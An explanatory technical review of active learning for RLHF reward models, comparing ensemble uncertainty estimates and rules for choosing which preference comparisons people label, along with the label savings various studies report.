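Ensembles had worked well in reinforcement learning before anyone applied them to language reward models. According to Gleave and Irving, Christiano and colleagues used a similar method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and found that it improved efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving wanted to know whether it would also reduce the number of labels needed when the reward model starts from a pretrained language model.

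The experiment used human comparisons of summaries from an earlier project. Most involved Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. People had already labelled all of them, but the experiment hid each label until the algorithm selected the comparison. The algorithm could select 4,096 comparisons for a reward model with 417 million parameters. For each selection, it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most useful.

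The team compared four ways of choosing:

- Random selection ignored the model's estimates.
- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison with a predicted probability nearest 0.5.
- The variance rule took the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most.
- Thompson sampling picked one member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

None of the three active methods was significantly more accurate than random selection across five training runs. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news article summaries.

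When Gleave and Irving trained the reward models on the full dataset, the models' probabilities matched the frequency of human choices well, and the match improved with more data and larger models. Poor calibration therefore doesn't explain this failure. But this kind of calibration concerns total uncertainty, and doesn't show which comparisons the models would predict better with more data.

Gleave and Irving considered three other explanations. The estimates of epistemic uncertainty might be poor, the rule for turning them into queries might be flawed, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative. To test the estimates alone, they replaced the human labellers with an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human data. They trained new ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. Because they knew those probabilities, they could measure each prediction's error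 without including the noise in the labels.

They then ranked the comparisons by the variance between members and by the actual error, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation would be 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives about 0.13, which they took to mean that the estimates explained at most 13% of the variance in the error. Larger models did modestly better. Bootstrapping appeared to help slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

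Gleave and Irving concluded that poor estimates were largely responsible for the failure, and suggested that the members were too alike. All of them began as copies of one language model, and fine-tuning on a small dataset changed them only slightly. Staying close to a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but it also removes the differences between members that active learning relies on to save labels. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several language models separately, or finding methods that need less diversity.

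Several limits weaken the experiment as evidence against active learning in general. It covered one fairly narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat. It used only existing pairs, and new pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative. There was also little room for improvement, since even with all the training labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8% of the TL;DR test comparisons, about 12 points better than guessing.

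### Whether the members were too alike

Eisenstein and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 25 models at each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when they ranked newly generated summaries, models from different pretraining runs agreed less than models from the same run. Two models from different runs would choose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

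Shared pretraining does make reward models more alike, as Gleave and Irving suspected. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not use the more varied ensembles to choose labels, so their experiment doesn't show that separate pretraining would have made active learning work. Even separately pretrained members shared some errors, which a policy could exploit during training. And few developers can afford to pretrain five large language models just for better uncertainty estimates.

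Larger models may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that as networks for recognising handwritten digits became wider, the mutual information in an ensemble, a measure of disagreement, shrank while accuracy stayed about the same. This may be because a wide network already averages over many different predictors, and two such averages can be alike even if their parts are not. Lower disagreement overall need not hurt query selection, which depends only on the order of the estimates. In the same experiment, ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing, even though they disagreed less overall. These were small image classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for reward models.

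Melo and colleagues returned to TL;DR with much larger models and offered a different explanation. They used ensembles of heads to select comparisons in batches of 320. Selecting by information alone still did no better than random selection on the TL;DR test set, even with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters. It did help when models trained on the same labels were tested on news articles, which were unlike the training text.

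Melo and colleagues found that the selected batches were repetitive: only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. The formula scores each comparison separately, so ten near-copies of a confusing comparison all get high scores, even though one label might settle all ten. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the rule was originally meant for choosing one item at a time and retraining the model after each. When Melo and colleagues added a term that favoured unfamiliar prompts, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on TL;DR.

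Two comparisons show that disagreement contributed to this gain. Removing the information term and keeping only the term for unfamiliar prompts gave worse results. Replacing information with total entropy also gave worse results, which Melo and colleagues attribute to noise in the preference labels. These comparisons are direct evidence that the decomposition helps with human comparisons, even when the members share a frozen backbone.

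Repetition is a less convincing explanation of the 2022 result. Gleave and Irving took the best of 16 randomly drawn comparisons each time, which limits how many near-copies can enter the training set. Melo and colleagues searched the whole pool for the highest scores. Weak estimates were probably the bigger problem in the earlier experiment, and repetition in the later one.

### Better estimates in 2026

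*RewardUQ* compares the four designs described above on newer models. It trains them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some backbones are general language models from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others are Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the paper tests them only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters.

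Calibration was measured by sorting predictions into groups by probability and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the answer won. In the two models examined in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 0.1 for every method. Each prediction also had an upper and a lower bound, and a second measure was how far the observed frequencies fell outside those bounds. This error was below 0.01 in those two models and typically below 0.04 elsewhere, although it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter backbone.

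These figures are less informative than they look. The error for the bounds doesn't penalise bounds that are too wide, so very cautious estimates can score well. Each method's settings were also chosen using calibration thresholds, before testing on RewardBench. And the test counts every comparison in both orders, so a model that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help choose queries.

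A second measure therefore combines accuracy with confidence. Each answer gets an interval of plausible rewards, and a prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The score rises when confident predictions are right and falls when they are wrong. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

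Model size and initialization (the model that training starts from) mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains tapered off, which the authors attribute to growing overconfidence. Methods that freeze the backbone did much better with a Skywork reward model as the backbone than with a general language model. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting model because their training also changes the embeddings.

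The advantage of a Skywork backbone comes from preference data that others have already collected. The backbone is useful to developers whose task resembles that data, but it is less certain to help with a specialised subject or an unusual group of users, where the existing preferences may not apply and new human labels would be most valuable.

*RewardUQ* deliberately studies the estimates apart from their uses and includes no active learning experiment, so it does not overturn the 2022 result. Gleave and Irving also found good calibration, but their ensembles failed to identify which comparisons to label. *RewardUQ*'s confidence score doesn't isolate disagreement either. In pair A of the earlier example, every member gives the two answers equal rewards, so the intervals coincide. In pair B, the members disagree, which makes the intervals wide enough to overlap. The score classes both predictions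 as unconfident, although only a label on B would be informative. The results are a good reason to repeat the 2022 test with a stronger starting model, but they don't show how it would turn out.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) ran a closer successor to the oracle experiment in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts from UltraFeedback, with a language model as a simulated labeller, and tested them on 37,614 comparisons from new prompts. On the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance between the five models, the ensemble agreed with the labeller 92.0% of the time. Agreement fell steadily as variance rose, to 59.4% in the highest tenth. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

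This signal is useful, but part of it may be noise. The test compared predictions with single verdicts, and a verdict on a close pair is partly chance, so some of the errors in the highest tenth may be impossible to fix with more labels. Gleave and Irving's oracle experiment avoided that problem by comparing probabilities. Formenti and colleagues also did not retrain their models on the high-variance comparisons, so their test doesn't show whether labelling those comparisons would help.

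Their figures also show that a developer who labeled only the tenth of comparisons with the highest variance would miss about five sixths of the ensemble's errors. The ensemble was wrong on 40.6% of that tenth, compared with 24.3% of all the comparisons. Some of the missed errors were on comparisons where the members agreed closely, since the ensemble was wrong 8% of the time even in the tenth with the lowest variance.

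## Choosing which comparisons people see

A loss estimate reduces labelling only when an acquisition rule uses it to choose which comparisons people judge. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and some contradict each other. For example, uncertainty sampling selects the pairs the model is least certain about, while a rule from 2024 selects the pairs it is most confident about.

### The query loop

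Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, wrote the loop out as an algorithm for a policy trained by DPO. With a label budget of B and batches of M comparisons, it runs B/M times:

1. Draw S prompts at random from a large collection.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each prompt.
3. Score every pair with the acquisition rule.
4. Send the M pairs with the highest scores to the labellers.
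5. Add the new labels to those from earlier rounds.
6. Train on all the labels so far, starting again from the original model.

In their experiment on summarising Reddit posts, S was 2,048 and M was 128, so one pair in 16 received a label. The answers were new in every round, so no existing dataset had labels for them, and the team used GPT-4 in place of human labellers. When asked about the same 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

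Starting again from the original model takes more computation each round, but it makes the comparison between rules fairer because the order in which labels arrived doesn't affect training. This approach makes sense when labels cost more than computation. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, used a loop that needs less computation. They scored 384 pairs at a time, used the labels of the best 64, and updated the policy with a single training step before scoring the next batch.

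The alternative is a fixed pool of answer pairs with hidden human labels. Gleave and Irving used this approach, as did Melo and colleagues later. It gives researchers real human judgements, but the answers come from older models.

The number of candidates per label also matters. A larger pool gives the rule more to choose from, but it takes more computation and makes errors in the estimates more harmful, because the highest scores in a large pool are more likely to be flukes. (Some systems have no fixed batch and send people every pair whose estimate crosses a threshold, while a model labels the rest.)

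### Small margins or large ones

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as a common way to choose pairs of answers. This rule selects the pairs with the smallest |m|, where the margin m is the difference between the two answers' rewards.

Muldrew and colleagues do the opposite. Their full method first keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy. It then has the policy write two answers to each prompt and selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They reason that a confident model is sometimes wrong, and that labeling a confident mistake corrects a large error.

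Whether this works depends on how often the model is wrong when it is confident. If labellers reject the model's ranking on a share e of the pairs with margin m, the average loss on those pairs is

average loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)) + e·m

The table compares this with the model's own estimate. For each margin, the last column gives the error rate above which a pair has a higher average loss than a pair with no margin.

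| Margin | Error rate the model expects | Expected loss by the model's own belief | Average loss if 30% of rankings are wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | – |
| 1 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.09 | 1.22 | 17% |

By the model's own estimate, a pair with a margin of 4 has an expected loss of only 0.09, so uncertainty sampling would give it low priority. But if the model ranks 30% of such pairs wrongly, their average loss is 1.22, well above the 0.693 of a pair with no margin. The large-margin rule therefore relies on the model being badly overconfident.

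A high loss doesn't guarantee that a label will be useful, because some of the loss may be noise. If the 30% reflects genuine disagreement among people, even a model that predicted the 70–30 split exactly would have an average loss of 0.61, so more labels could remove only about half of the 1.22. That is still more than they could remove on pairs that split people evenly, where the loss of 0.693 is all noise.

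Muldrew and colleagues defend their rule with the DPO gradient, which determines how one label changes the policy's parameters. The gradient contains a factor equal to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. With a margin of 4, this factor is 0.98 if the model's ranking is wrong and 0.02 if it is right. At an error rate of 30%, it averages 0.31, below the 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Other things being equal, large-margin pairs produce bigger updates on average only if the model is wrong more than half the time. But the direction of the updates also matters, because labels on evenly split pairs push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out, while labels on pairs where the model is overconfident keep pushing it the same way.

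The team found that the model's probabilities for the randomly chosen pairs were spread fairly evenly. The large-margin rule selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, as intended, but it also selected pairs on which the model was confidently right and could learn little.

How well the rule works also depends on the stage of training. In the first round, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the margins carry no information. Later, if training goes well, the model ranks most of the large-margin pairs correctly. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for its own results with the rule, which did well on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but worse than random selection on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Before using the rule, a developer could label a small random sample of large-margin pairs and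 check whether the error rate is above the break-even point.

The entropy step adds a lot of computation. For the Reddit summaries, the method starts by sampling eight answers to each of 8,192 prompts to estimate the entropy, a total of 65,536 summaries for every 128 labels. The large-margin rule alone needs 4,096 summaries. Muldrew and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding entropy, which is unsurprising because answer entropy also measures variety of wording. They recommend using the margin by itself.

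### The effect of a label on the parameters

A margin describes what the model currently predicts, but not how much it would learn from the answer. Lin, Verma and colleagues base their rule on the second question. For each answer, they compute the gradient of its implicit reward, a list of numbers showing how the reward responds to a small change in each parameter. Write g for the difference between the gradients of the two answers. ActiveDPO selects the pair with the largest value of

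√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where V = λI + Σ g gᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs selected so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. The score has the same form as the uncertainty of the Bayesian linear head described earlier, with gradients in place of embeddings. A pair scores highly if labeling it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier labels mostly did not.

For example, suppose gradients have only two coordinates, λ is 1, and labellers have already judged nine pairs with g = (1, 0). Another such pair would score √(1/10), or 0.32, while a pair with g = (0, 1) would score 1. After the algorithm selects that pair and updates V, the next one like it would score 0.71. ActiveDPO makes this update after every selection, even within a batch, so it doesn't fill the batch with near-copies.

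A full gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, which means billions for these models. Lin, Verma and colleagues reduce the size in two steps. They compute gradients only for low-rank adapters, which are 1–2% of the size of the full model, and then use a random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Using fewer numbers gave worse results, and using more gave no improvement. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because an answer's length affects the magnitude of its gradient. (The paper describes longer answers as having smaller gradients in one explanation and larger gradients in another.) The scaling helped on long-form question answering but made little difference on summaries.

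A theorem supports the rule by showing that, for a sufficiently wide, fully connected network, the error in the predicted reward difference is very likely to be below a multiple of the score plus a small remainder. However, one of the two results that the proof relies on has not been established for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The theorem also assumes an extra penalty during training that the experiments leave out. It is therefore better treated as motivation for the rule than as a guarantee.

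In each round of the experiments, the policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the rule selected 50 of them. ActiveDPO produced policies with higher average rewards than random selection, the large-margin rule and a method designed for linear rewards. The tests covered three language models, on Reddit summaries and long-form answers to questions. However, a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the labels, and a reward model also scored the policies, so the experiment shows that ActiveDPO quickly learned a simulated labeller's preferences. People's labels are noisier, and Lin, Verma and colleagues expect the differences between rules to shrink on very noisy data.

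They also tested whether the best data depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on separate halves of a dataset, then trained both copies on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave the best result for one copy gave the worst result for the other. This supports using estimates from the model being trained, and suggests a developer can't always reuse comparisons selected for a different model.

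### The Sharpe-ratio rule

Belakaria and colleagues also start from the gradient, but they consider the different updates that the two possible labels would produce. Their score is the average size of the two updates divided by the standard deviation of their sizes. In finance this is the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its risk.

They show why the denominator is needed with a pair in which one answer is sensible and the other is gibberish. If a labeller preferred the gibberish, the update would be very large, and this possibility raises the average. But the label will almost certainly favour the sensible answer, and the model will learn very little from it. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the score of such a pair, which the large-margin rule would rank near the top.

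Calculating two gradients for every candidate would be slow. Belakaria and colleagues avoid this by showing that the two DPO updates differ only in direction and by a factor of γ = exp(m) in size. The rest of the gradient cancels from the ratio. If both labels are equally likely, the score is

score = (1 + γ) / |1 − γ|

This needs only the implicit rewards, which take four forward passes per pair. A second version, W-SHARP, weights the two labels by the probabilities the model assigns them instead of treating them as equally likely.

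With γ = exp(m), the formula simplifies further to 1/tanh(|m|/2). For W-SHARP, the same algebra gives 1/sinh(|m|/2). A margin of 0.7 scores 2.97 under the first version and 2.80 under the second, while a margin of 4 scores 1.04 and 0.28. Both versions of this finance-inspired score fall steadily as the margin grows, so they rank pairs in exactly the same order as uncertainty sampling, which selects the smallest margins.

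Given the same model and the same candidates, the two versions select the same pairs, which also explains why they performed about equally well. Belakaria and colleagues instead took the similar performance as a sign that the model's own probabilities add little to the selection.

The experiments are still a useful test of uncertainty sampling with DPO. They used two datasets of human preferences and three language models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained on selected pairs had win rates up to 5% higher than those trained on random pairs. So choosing pairs with small margins can beat random selection in DPO, even though Muldrew and colleagues had success with large margins. The two teams used different models, data and training loops, so their results don't settle which rule is better.

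### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Statisticians developed methods for choosing which measurements to make in an expensive experiment long before language models existed. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), later published as *Active Reward Modeling*, applies these methods to preference labels. It treats the last layer of a reward model as a linear model, whose weights turn the features that the earlier layers compute for each answer into a reward.

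Write d for the difference between the features of two answers, and p for the predicted probability that a person prefers the first. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a batch of labels would determine the weights, is

F = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

D-optimal design selects the batch that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A pair contributes a lot if its answers have very different features and the outcome is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues illustrate why predictability matters with chess, where you learn little about either player's skill from a game between a world champion and a beginner.

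The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a margin of 0 and 0.018 for a margin of 4, so D-optimal design gives much less weight to pairs with large margins. ActiveDPO's score has no such factor. But D-optimal design doesn't always select the closest pairs. In a reward model with a single weight, the margin is proportional to d, and the information in a label is proportional to m²p(1 − p). This is zero for a margin of 0, because comparing two answers with identical features provides no information about the weight. It peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the model gives one answer a 0.92 probability of being preferred. With many weights, a pair with no margin can still be informative, because its answers may differ in several features whose effects on the reward cancel out. This is the reasoning behind the paper's advice to look for varied features and moderate differences in reward.

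Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing every possible set of, say, 125 pairs out of 20,000. Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting with a batch of all candidate pairs, calculating how strongly the determinant depends on each one, and keeping the most influential ones. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately against the whole pool, so two near-copies get almost the same score and can both enter the batch.

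Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using published reward models as simulated labellers. Each round began with 500 prompts and ten answers per prompt, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts the information from earlier labels required fewer labels for learning to rank answers than the other rules, which included uncertainty sampling, the large-margin rule and BatchBALD, a version of the information measure designed for batches. Their results also varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method works because the features of modern language models already have a nearly linear relationship with the reward.

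Nearly all RLHF data compare two answers to the same prompt, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require this. When the experiment allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, every rule needed fewer labels, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. This result may not carry over to human labellers, because the simulated labellers only had to compare two scores, while a person might find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation.

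### Width and location

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that classical design criteria target the wrong quantity for this problem. D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Both are meant to narrow the confidence intervals around the margins. But predicting which of two answers people prefer only requires knowing whether the margin is above or below zero. If the whole interval lies above zero, narrowing it doesn't change the prediction.

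Their greedy rule therefore combines the width of the interval with its location. It selects the pair with the largest value of

remaining uncertainty = w − |m|

where w is half the width of the confidence interval around the estimated margin m. The result is positive only if the interval includes zero. Three invented pairs show how this differs from other rules.

| Pair | Estimated margin | Half-width | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
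|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 |

A rule based only on width selects pair 1, although its ranking is already clear. Uncertainty sampling selects pair 2, which would probably remain close to a tie however many labels people provide. The greedy rule selects pair 3, where the ranking is unresolved and the model still has a lot to learn.

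Zhao and Jun show how large the difference can be in a simple case with d unrelated pairs. One pair has a small true margin ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. Selecting by width spreads the labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every ranking right. The greedy rule stops selecting a pair once its ranking is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, selecting by width needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

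The example also shows a weakness in the goal. A margin of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one answer and 47.5% prefer the other. The greedy rule uses about half of its 200 labels to find which answer has the slight majority, though a chatbot would lose little by giving either one. Counting every ranking equally makes sense for an accuracy benchmark, but a developer who cares about answer quality might prefer to leave near-ties unresolved.

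The argument applies most strongly to rules like ActiveDPO's, which ignore the margin. It applies less to the version of D-optimal design that Shen and colleagues use, where the factor p(1 − p) already gives settled pairs less weight. But that factor treats the estimated margin as exact, so it can't distinguish a margin of 3 based on many labels from one based on very few.

Zhao and Jun also present a more complex algorithm and prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, provided that the true margins are bounded. For the proof to hold, people must label all the selected pairs a second time at the end, because the usual confidence intervals don't hold for data selected based on earlier labels. They tested this algorithm only on synthetic data.

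Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human labels from Anthropic's data, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up near the end. This fits the formula, since the width dominates when there are few labels and the margin matters more as the intervals shrink. Zhao and Jun instead attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels, but their formula for it includes p(1 − p), which depends on the labels.

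In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five others, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some confidence intervals for its advantage included zero. These results therefore support the case against classical design less strongly than the theory does.

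### Keeping a batch varied

Developers send comparisons to labellers in batches, because retraining after every label would be slow and would keep the labellers waiting. A rule that scores each comparison separately can fill a batch with near-duplicates, as Melo and colleagues found with the information measure. Near-duplicates were easy to pick because their pool had about 92,000 comparisons but only around 14,000 distinct prompts.

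Their remedy, a method called BAL-PM, adds the term for unfamiliar prompts to the score:

score = information + β × entropy of the selected prompts

The first term is the disagreement between ensemble members, as before. The second measures how widely the selected prompts are spread in the language model's embedding space, and β sets its weight. Here entropy describes the set of prompts, not a prediction or a policy's answers, and calculating it requires no labels.

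To estimate this entropy, the algorithm first finds the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbours in the whole pool. A prompt in a sparse region has distant neighbours and gets a higher score. The algorithm then counts how many prompts within that distance it has already selected, and lowers the score for each one. The second selected neighbour lowers the score half as much as the first, and the third lowers it a third as much as the first. After each selection the algorithm updates the counts but not the information scores, so it can fill a batch without retraining the ensemble.

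With this term, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts for most of the training. The 33% saving in labels on Reddit summaries stayed between 31% and 33% when the team replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. When the test comparisons were about news articles, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random selection. It also did better than three methods that add variety by choosing pairs at random, with more informative pairs more likely to be chosen.

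These figures are stronger evidence than most in this area because the labels came from people. They measure how well a reward model predicts human choices, but the team did not use that model to train a policy. The method also depends on the embeddings. Melo and colleagues warn that if nonsensical prompts are scattered widely across the embedding space, the entropy term will favour them and labellers will waste time on them. The term also depends only on the prompt, so it gives the same bonus to every pair of answers to that prompt.

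Smaller batches are another way to limit repetition. Shen and colleagues tried sizes from 125 to 1,000 and found that, with D-optimal design, the reward model learned more from the same number of labels when the batches were small. They recommend frequent updates because retraining their small reward model on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. But collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 takes 80 rounds, compared with ten for batches of 1,000. For a team of human labellers, the delay between rounds could outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

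### Prompts, answers and computing cost

A rule that scores pairs can choose between answers only if there are several pairs for each prompt. In the experiments of Muldrew and colleagues, the policy wrote just two answers to each prompt, so the large-margin rule was in practice choosing prompts as well. ActiveDPO had three pairs per prompt to choose from, and Shen and colleagues had 45. (Other rules, such as maximum-variance selection and DeltaUCB, start from many answers to one prompt and decide which two a person should compare.)

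The rules also differ in how much computation they need before anyone provides a label.

| Rule | What it chooses | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Pairs | One pass per answer through a reward model, or four passes per pair for implicit rewards |
| Active Preference Learning | Prompts by entropy, then pairs by margin | Eight sampled answers per prompt for the entropy, then four passes per pair |
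| ActiveDPO | Pairs | A forward and a backward pass per answer, plus work with a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers |
| Sharpe-ratio rule | Pairs | Four passes per pair |
| D-optimal design | Pairs, including pairs across prompts | One embedding per answer, then matrix calculations on the features of a small network |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Pairs | One embedding per answer, then a linear model and its confidence intervals |
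| BAL-PM | Prompts by entropy and pairs by information | One embedding per prompt and per answer, then an ensemble of small networks and a count of neighbours |

The rules that work on stored embeddings take the least computation to repeat. This advantage disappears if the policy generates new answers in every round, since each new answer needs a new embedding. ActiveDPO has to recompute its gradients every round even if the answers stay the same, because the gradients change with the policy. Lin, Verma and colleagues consider this worthwhile because human labels usually cost far more than the computation. That is more likely to be true when the labellers are experts than when a comparison costs a few cents.

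## How many labels the method has saved

Reported savings range from none to 90% of labels. They vary partly because the methods differ and partly because the teams chose different baselines.

### Early results on robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned instead from contractors who compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A comparison took three to five seconds on average. With 700 human labels per task, the robotics agents performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari agents, with 5,500 labels each, had more difficulty matching ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did as well or better on some games.

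The reward came from an ensemble of three models, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. The algorithm considered ten candidate comparisons for each one it showed a person, and it chose those on which the three models' predictions varied most. To see what this rule contributed, the team replaced it with random choice in a test with simulated labels. The paper calls the rule a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse on some tasks.

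Most of the saving came from learning a reward model at all. The agents could train on its predictions for as long as they needed, so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. When people made all the comparisons at the start of training, however, the agents performed poorly. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies.

The experiments also compared human labels with simulated ones. On the robotics tasks, human labels were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated labels. On most Atari games, they did as well as simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched the performance of 40% fewer simulated labels. Human labellers sometimes made mistakes, which the simulated labeller never did, and different contractors judged by different standards.

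Later results on control tasks are just as mixed. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation written to explain the 2017 results, found that the benefit over random choice depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) concluded that ensembles were at least as good as random choice, while dropout was often worse. Its results include one exception for ensembles, a traffic-merging task on which random choice scored 110.1 and ensemble disagreement scored 89.0. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed helped only modestly, and clip length mattered more.

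### A tenfold saving with a fixed policy

Gleave and Irving's null result in 2022 suggested that the method might be harder to apply to language models. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a benefit in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm chose two for a simulated labeller to compare. The simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The policy stayed fixed throughout. For each test prompt, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 answers, and the simulated labeller compared that pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

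The team compared four ways of choosing the two answers:

- Passive exploration took two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured answers with a high predicted reward, using a single reward model.
- Infomax took the pair on which the ensemble's predicted probabilities varied most.
- Double Thompson sampling drew one ensemble member at random and took its favourite answer, then drew again until another member had a different favourite.

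Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates. Since every method had the same prompts, candidates and labeller, this is good evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty was useful.

Infomax did very well at first but then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps selecting any answer whose reward is uncertain, even if earlier labels have shown that answer to be poor. Double Thompson sampling selects only answers that might be the best.

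The baseline was somewhat weak because the reward models trained only on the latest 3,200 labels at any time. Passive exploration could therefore never learn from all 30,000 labels at once, as an ordinary reward model would. However, the labels were realistically noisy. The simulated labeller gave the same answer to a repeated question with an average probability of 0.62, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's annotators.

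### Updating the policy as labels arrive

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the same Google DeepMind group trained the policy as well. Asghari and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 varied prompts covering topics such as writing, coding and maths. Their full method repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
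2. An ensemble of 100 members predicts the choice for every pair.
3. The pair with the greatest variance in predicted probability goes to the labeller.
4. The 64 new labels update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The reward model's predictions update the policy, which then answers the next batch.

The ensemble is an epistemic neural network, which takes an index number as an extra input. Index 0 gives the ordinary reward estimate, and each index from 1 to 100 adds the output of a different pair of small networks. One network in each pair learns from the labels, while the other keeps its random starting weights to stop the members from all converging. The small networks together add less than 5% to the size of the reward model. Unlike in the frozen designs described earlier, the backbone also keeps learning, through the ordinary estimate.

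The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between those would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method reached the win rate that conventional offline RLHF reached with 200,000. That would cut the labelling bill estimated earlier from $260,000 to $26,000. The method doesn't seem to achieve this by generating more text. It generates about 32 answers per label, or 640,000 in total, while the offline method generates about four per label, or 800,000.

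Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the saving. The offline baseline collects all its comparisons on answers from the original policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates both models after every 64 labels, just as the full method does, but sends the labeller two of the 16 answers at random. This version also did much better than the offline baseline. The further improvement from online training to the full method is the effect of choosing the pairs. (The full method also has a larger final layer in its reward model, but the paper reports that this didn't help the other versions.)

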